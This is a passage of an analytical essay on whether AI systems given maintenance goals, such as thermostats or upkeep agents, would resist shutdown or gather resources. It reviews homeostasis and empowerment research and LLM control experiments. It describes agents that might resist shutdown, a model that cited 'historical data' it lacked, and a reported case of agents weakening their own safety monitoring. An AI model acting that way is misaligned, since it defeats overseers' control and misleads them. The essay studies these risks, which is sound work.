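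The objection seems right about limits on effort, because laziness limits how much the AI does itself but not how much happens as a result. The reply that copying takes effort is not enough, because copying only needs to be easier than the alternative. Legal responsibility doesn't restrain an AI either, unless its goals reflect it. The reply is much stronger on side effects. If the AI counts the harm the copy would do at 0.01 points, making the copy is no longer worthwhile. But this works only if the designer has included that harm among the goals and the AI can foresee it. His remark about taking the paperclips away is also useful, because it replaces "keep 100 paperclips in the bin" with a task that has an end. A similar change for the room would be to keep it at 20 °C for as long as the tenant wants it heated.

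Another commenter supported the design for agents that have roughly human intelligence, speed and ways to act, and that can't make lots of copies of themselves. Much of the safety then comes from limiting what the agents can do. There may also be little demand for modest AI. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the same supplement, argues that companies are unlikely to build lazy systems because users want their requests carried out well.

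### Regulators that maintain themselves

If a regulator only has to keep the room warm, shutting it down doesn't defeat its task as long as another heater takes over, but shutdown does defeat the task if the regulator has to maintain itself.

Some researchers propose building such machines. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world "should hold its own meta-goal of self-preservation", as living things do. They expect machines with something like homeostasis to work better across a range of environments and to have an equivalent of feeling. The designer would build in self-preservation from the start, so it wouldn't have to arise from some other goal.

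Even so, the exact variable matters. A rover that keeps its battery above 20% has a goal about its own body, but if its operators switch it off with a full battery, the battery stays nearly full and the condition continues to hold. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes variables of this kind, such as energy, heat and mechanical strain, each with a preferred range. The machine's reward is

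r = r_task − λc,

where c measures how far the internal variables are outside their ranges and λ sets how much that matters. A heating controller of this sort would ease off when its motor overheated, and nothing in the formula obliges a designer to count being switched off as a deviation.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) in effect treats permanent shutdown as a threat. Its agents maintain *integrity*, which means staying out of *terminal states*, such as permanent shutdown, from which they can never act again. To stay out of these states for as long as possible, the agents maximise *empowerment*, a measure of how much their actions influence the future. In a simple case where each action reliably leads to its own result, an agent that can bring about eight different futures has 3 bits of empowerment, and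 none after a permanent shutdown.

Pursuing empowerment turns an agent's drive to maintain itself into a drive to maximise something, because the agent can usually find a way to have more options even when its battery is full. It also reverses the role of requisite variety. A designer who follows Ashby's law adds actions to deal with particular disturbances, whereas an agent that maximises empowerment has reason to acquire new ways to act before it knows how it will use them.

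Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction", but they think powerful agents with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. They expect vulnerable agents to be cautious about irreversible actions. They also argue that cooperation often opens more options than conflict, so an agent that depends on others may come to protect them.

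An experiment with much simpler agents suggests that depending on a partner is not enough to make an agent help it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained an agent that had food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner that had none. Each agent's energy was high or low, and a high level had a 10% chance of dropping at every step. The run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps. The agent with the food did not learn to share when it regulated only its own energy, even if it could observe that its partner was low. It learned to share only when its partner's deviation from the energy set point was added to its own at half weight.

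This follows from the penalties, which were about 0.05 for high energy and 3.0 for low. An agent with high energy that passes the food has a 10% chance of going low, an expected loss of about 0.29. It gets nothing in return without the coupling, but with it, feeding a partner whose energy is low gains about 1.47. Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger environments where the agents could move.

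So a designer who wants a self-maintaining agent to care about people may have to build that in as well. But an agent that cares about someone doesn't necessarily defer to her. If the AI in the flat counted the tenant's warmth as part of its own well-being, it would have another reason to stop her turning off the heating.

A regulator of something other than itself can have a similar problem if the variable it controls is a rate of change. Slime Mold Time Mold warns against telling a greenhouse AI to keep the number of plants doubling every week. That target is as constant as 20 °C, but ten plants become more than ten billion in 30 weeks. No amount of space is enough to sustain that growth for long.

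### Opponents

One participant in the forum discussion about homeostatic agents argued that designers won't be able to keep regulators simple, because simple regulators are easy to exploit. A neighbour can get a thermostat to heat a room to 40 °C by holding an ice pack against its sensor. Anyone who knows what such a regulator responds to can manipulate it, so it works as a tool under its owner's control but would fail at fighting a war or keeping order. As attackers become more capable, defenders have to optimise harder. The participant suggested thinking less about why a tutoring program would turn against people and more about a program that protects someone's friends from scammers and hostile states.

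The discussion's original poster answered that maximisers are also exploitable wherever their picture of the world is wrong. He also thought that regulators with predictable needs make better partners. The critic replied that this same predictability makes regulators exploitable, since an opponent can list their weaknesses.

Requisite variety partly supports the critic. Unlike the weather, an opponent looks for gaps in a thermostat's responses, and may invent a ninth disturbance as soon as the regulator can handle eight. Competition therefore creates a steady demand for wider threat models and larger action spaces. But much of the defence can be passive, like a tortoise's shell. A locked cover keeps an ice pack off the sensor, and a second sensor will reveal many false readings. Neither gives the regulator a new way to act on people. People can also handle the unusual cases, though they may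 be too slow if the attacks are automated.

The harder problem is that an opponent may want to switch the regulator off. A hospital's heating system should not stop on an intruder's command, so it has to distinguish an intruder from the owner. Suppose it blocks 99% of false shutdown commands but also rejects 1% of genuine ones. If its designers tighten the test to block more intruders, it will probably reject the owner more often, and some of those rejections may come in an emergency. The owner needs a way to stop the system without passing its test, such as a switch in a locked room. An intruder could also use that switch, but it is protected by a lock rather than by a system that can plan.

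The argument from opponents is convincing about incentives. Designers in a conflict will probably add these ingredients, and may add several together. But the argument doesn't show that every use of a regulator is a conflict, and most room thermostats have no opponent.

### Combinations that complete the argument

The original argument needs a system that will act against shutdown and has the means to do it. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) attributes self-preserving behaviour in AI agents to pursuing a goal with tools and awareness of the situation, and holds that it requires no survival instinct. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the two studies of self-preservation it reviews tested only how real AI systems react to acute threats, not resource acquisition or long-term prevention. The entries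 below therefore follow from the mechanisms and the worked examples.

| What the designer adds | Example | Resists shutdown? | Gathers resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | Predictive control of one heater | No | No |
| Wider threat model | A controller that can read about the closure but can set only the heater | No | No |
| More actions | A thermostat that orders oil when the room is cold | Not by design, though a blind search could find a way | Only as a fixed response, or by mistake |
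| Demand for certainty | A 99% target for a controller with one heater | No | No |
| Self-maintenance | A rover that recharges when its battery is low | No | Until the battery is full |
| Shutdown as a threat, and an action that blocks it | A fixed rule that locks the plug cover when someone approaches | Yes, for the kinds of shutdown the rule covers | No |
| Lookahead, wider threats and more actions | The AI in the flat, with a limit on acceptable risk | Yes, if the risk exceeds the limit or blocking is worth the loss | Until it has enough for the task |
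| The same, with a demand for certainty | The AI in the flat, told to make sure | Yes, unless its other goals outweigh this | For as long as more resources add certainty at an acceptable cost |
| Lookahead, more actions and a drive to keep its own options open | An agent that maximises empowerment over a long horizon | Yes, even if a replacement would do the job | With no natural stopping point |

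## What language models do when given upkeep tasks

Among today's systems, a language model that can plan and use tools is the closest to the AI in the flat. Researchers have asked language models to keep levels and temperatures near a target, mostly in simulation. When the models failed, it was because they controlled the level or temperature poorly. None of them acted to stop people from interfering with its task, but the tests gave them little or no opportunity to.

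### One level, then two

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can handle the kind of homeostatic goals that Pihlakas recommends for AI. They used two small models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, in four text-only environments, with 10 trials of 100 steps in each. At every step the model read the current numbers, replied with one or two whole numbers, and received its reward as text. The environments were:

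- *One level.* The model consumes food to hold a level in its simulated body near a target while random fluctuations push the level up and down.
- *Two levels.* The same, with two levels that don't affect each other, each with its own food and a target of 100.
- *A renewable resource.* The model harvests potatoes, and more grow back if it leaves more in the ground.
- *Two stores.* The model divides up to ten units per step between two stores, and each further unit in a store earns less than the one before.

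The first two are upkeep tasks in the strict sense. Their rewards ignored small deviations, much as a thermostat does inside its dead band.

With one level, both models mostly succeeded. They corrected shortfalls and, when the level was too high, waited for it to come down.

With two levels, runs often began well and then went badly wrong. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini added 15 to the second level at step 31, when that level was already 301 above its target. It then added 20, 25, 30 and 35. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the run ended with the level 10,978 above a target of 100. The model regulated the first level quite well during the same run. In every step that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print from it, the first level is within 10 of its target, and at the last step, when it was 6 too low, the model added exactly 6.

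Other failures were milder. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied only with 0 and 7 for a long stretch and left the second level 10 to 15 too high. Sometimes a model stopped correcting a level that had drifted. Some trials went well to the end, but once the models flip, "they usually do not recover", according to Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta's forum post about the same experiments, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*.

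The models' failures with the potatoes were less dramatic. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then harvested 2, 3 and 4 in rotation. It could have taken 4 every time, because the stock returned to 20 even after a harvest of 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too many for the stock to regrow well. With the two stores, both models tended to put everything into one. One Claude 3.5 Haiku run ended with 1,076 units in one store and 154 in the other. Performance improved when the models were told explicitly that balancing was beneficial, but even then one GPT-4o mini run ended with 125 and 1,105.

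### The same fluctuations under a one-line rule

A rule that adds only what is missing would do well at the two-level task. For a level x with a target of 100, it adds

max(0, 100 − x)

and does this separately for each level. It has no memory and makes no predictions.

The table shows ten steps from another GPT-4o mini trial, starting where Pihlakas and Kuriakose mark the beginning of the failure, when the second level was 1 above its target. The last column shows where the rule would have left that level, given the same fluctuations the model faced.

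| Step | Fluctuation | Model adds | Distance from target | Rule adds | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | +3 | 4 | +8 | 0 | +4 |
| 43 | 0 | 3 | +11 | 0 | +4 |
| 44 | −5 | 4 | +10 | 0 | −1 |
| 45 | −1 | 3 | +12 | 1 | −1 |
| 46 | −2 | 4 | +14 | 1 | −2 |
| 47 | +1 | 5 | +20 | 2 | +1 |
| 48 | −2 | 6 | +24 | 0 | −1 |
| 49 | −7 | 7 | +24 | 1 | −7 |
| 50 | −3 | 6 | +27 | 7 | −3 |
| 51 | +2 | 8 | +37 | 3 | +2 |

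The model added 50 units in ten steps, while the rule would have added 15. By step 100 the model's level was 227 above its target.

The task makes the models look worse than they otherwise might, because their replies can't be negative. A level that is too high comes down only when a fluctuation lowers it, so a single reply that is too large can keep the readings off target for a long time. Even the rule would end up 50 above the target after ten upward fluctuations of 5 in a row.

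This doesn't account for the big failures. The largest upward push in the printed steps is 5, and a hundred of those would total 500, so nearly all of the 10,978 must have come from the model's own additions. In a third trial, the second level was 48 above target at step 62, and GPT-4o mini correctly added almost nothing for five steps. The level fell to 31. Then the model began adding 5 at a time, and the level was 131 above target when the run ended.

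### Why the models drift

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four hypotheses and don't claim to have tested any of them:

- The models imitate themselves. A language model predicts how a text continues, and after many steps the text in front of it consists largely of its own earlier moves. It may continue that pattern instead of following the instructions.
- When uncertain, the models fall back on the assumption, common in reinforcement learning, that more reward is always available from more of the same.
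- Their training added up different rewards in a linear way, so that a large gain on one objective could make up for neglecting another.
- Long repetition shifts the models' internal activity towards more erratic behaviour. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this with stress or boredom in people, but they advise caution about the comparison.

The extreme run fits imitation better than maximisation. The food supply was unlimited and nothing capped the replies, so a model maximising the number could have answered "a million" at step 31. Instead it answered 15, 20, 25, 30, as someone continuing a number sequence would, even though the rewards indicated that the level was too high.

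But imitation doesn't obviously explain why the first level stayed under control in the same replies, or why the equally repetitive one-level task hardly ever went wrong. A later 2026 version of *BioBlue* makes imitation its main hypothesis and leaves open why the problem appears only with more than one objective.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) proposes that a language model frequently works out its goal again from the instructions rather than carrying it forward from one step to the next. On this account, the model reads its progress from the growing text and picks its next action by comparing that progress with the goal. This is a little like a thermostat comparing the reading with the set point. But a thermostat's past switching can't affect the comparison, whereas a language model's past replies are part of the text it reads, so the model could imitate them. Whether this happened in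 BioBlue is a guess.

In the two-level task, the latest readings are enough to choose the right reply, so a simple test would be to give a model only those readings and the instructions. If it still ran away, imitation of its earlier moves could not be the cause. Training might also help. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer.

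### How far the result goes

BioBlue establishes that these failures happen but not how often. Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked out the failed runs by hand and give no aggregate scores. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averaging would hide the pattern, because the failures begin at different steps and sometimes affect one level, sometimes the other. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but it would not have stopped them from counting how many of the ten trials failed. (The raw logs are public, so somebody else could.)

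The instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" may also have contributed. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ask whether the models would behave differently if they saw only the levels and no rewards.

More importantly for the power-seeking argument, no model in BioBlue gathered power or resisted anyone. The environments contained no off switch and no other people, and the models could only reply with numbers. "Runaway optimiser" in the paper's title also suggests a closer link to that argument than there is. In the power-seeking argument, a system goes to extremes because extremes serve its goal. GPT-4o mini went to an extreme that ruined the condition it was supposed to maintain, which is closer to the thermostat that orders oil all weekend because its sensor has stuck.

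### Newer models and real heaters

Nobody appears to have published results for BioBlue's two-level task on models newer than the original two. AI has improved greatly since 2024, so even if those two models' failure rates were known, they would be weak evidence about current models. The closest tests of later models involve heating and cooling.

In *ThermoLLM*, Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026) put an OpenAI model that they call GPT Sol-6 in charge of a simulated office with five zones. Every 15 minutes, the model received the current readings, a description of how the zones and equipment were connected, and a record of the last ten steps. It then planned heating and cooling set points for the next 75 minutes, but the system applied only the first 15 minutes of each plan. A separate check rejected any set point outside fixed limits (12 to 23.25 °C for heating). Each run lasted a simulated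 week, or 672 decisions.

The table shows the percentage of readings taken during occupied hours that fell outside the comfortable range, for the model and for a fixed seasonal schedule of set points.

| Location | Schedule, January | Model, January | Schedule, June | Model, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 62.0 | 5.4 | 18.2 | 19.6 |
| New York | 56.7 | 5.9 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| Arizona | 21.5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |

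In January the model was far better. In June the schedule kept people slightly more comfortable in all three places but used more energy, so Bhatt and colleagues rank the model first throughout on energy and comfort combined. The January comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage. In Chicago the schedule's average reading was just above the lower limit of the comfortable range, and a slightly warmer schedule would probably have removed many of the violations.

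The model was also consistent. Over five repeats of the Arizona week in June, its energy use varied by less than 1 kWh around an average of 305 kWh. In week-long runs, the check had to replace the model's set points about once every two runs.

In ThermoLLM, a newer model controlled five zones for 672 steps without running away. The test differs from BioBlue in too many ways to show that the problem found there has gone. ThermoLLM showed the model only two and a half hours of its own history, which left it less to imitate, and the limits on the set points would have stopped a runaway early. The ingredients of power-seeking were also limited, since the model had a short lookahead, no threats to deal with beyond weather and occupancy, and only ten numbers to set. It was doing a predictive controller's job, with no more scope to protect itself than such a controller has.

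Tests on real equipment are rarer. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, used GPT-4o to control the temperature of an acrylic greenhouse, about half a metre across, with a 100-watt heater, a fan and a live plant. GPT-4o followed the target temperature reasonably well from the prompt alone. Adding a predictive model for testing actions changed how it used the heater but did not reliably reduce the error. When the prompt included an instruction to use the fan as little as possible, the versions with a predictive model followed it but then had difficulty cooling the greenhouse.

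In one of their examples, the model was supposed to warm the greenhouse from 28.4 to 31 °C, using records of an earlier run as a guide, but it failed to retrieve the records. It set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan, which cools the greenhouse, and justified this by citing "historical data" that it didn't have. A thermostat with a broken sensor also keeps running, but it doesn't give a false explanation that might reassure the operator. Rasheed and colleagues note that a quick look at the log was enough to expose the failure.

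*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies, published up to March 2026, of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four had reached a pilot and none reported sustained use. The reviewers judged none of the systems ready for industry to adopt. They recommend using language models to read manuals, tidy up data and advise operators, and leaving regulation to conventional controllers.

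A language model can also design the regulator. In *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (2026), models write a PID controller, or another standard type, to hold a constant target, then revise it after seeing how it performs in simulation. In one version of the test, the model stops as soon as the controller meets the criteria, so the model has an achievement goal and only the simple controller has the maintenance goal. This seems attractive for heating a room, because the model is no longer running by the time there is a working controller that someone might want to switch off.

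In the longest upkeep run, an informal one, the developer Martin DeVido put Anthropic's Claude in charge of a tomato plant named Sol. According to dri.es' *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, Claude checked the temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture about every 30 minutes and could operate a grow light, a heat mat, a fan and a water pump. The plant survived 100 days with no human intervention, according to the listing for DeVido's talk at an Anthropic event, *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026). That would be about 4,800 checks. The system crashed on day 30, and the design includes a separate guardian program for recovering from failures. One plant with no comparison is weak evidence about reliability, but it suggests that a language model can maintain several conditions for months.

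*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had older models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that broke down after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. These breakdowns did not coincide with the model's context window filling up, which matches the findings of BioBlue, the paper by Pihlakas and colleagues that cites *Vending-Bench*.

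### Agents with broad actions

Agents in ordinary use can do far more than any of these controllers. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

At least two of the ingredients were present. The agents had a large action space, which included the monitoring software. They could also reason about the monitoring, since they considered whether to preserve it before they weakened it. It is less clear that they treated it as a threat. There is also no sign of a maintenance goal. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) places the incidents in internal coding tasks, which normally end when the code works.

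The cause can't be determined from the incidents, because an agent that misreads an instruction and an agent that wants less oversight may take the same action. Several factors were also present together, and nobody had varied them one at a time. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents pushed on too far with their tasks, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

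An experiment could distinguish misreading an ambiguous instruction from the start of power-seeking. Researchers could give agents the same job with and without the instruction, and with monitoring that either obstructs the work or doesn't. If the agents weakened the monitoring only when given the instruction, misreading would be the likelier explanation. If they also weakened it without the instruction, but only when it obstructed the work, that would look more like the start of power-seeking. To test upkeep in particular, researchers could give half of the agents a job that ends, such as repairing a heating program, and the other half the job of keeping that program running indefinitely.
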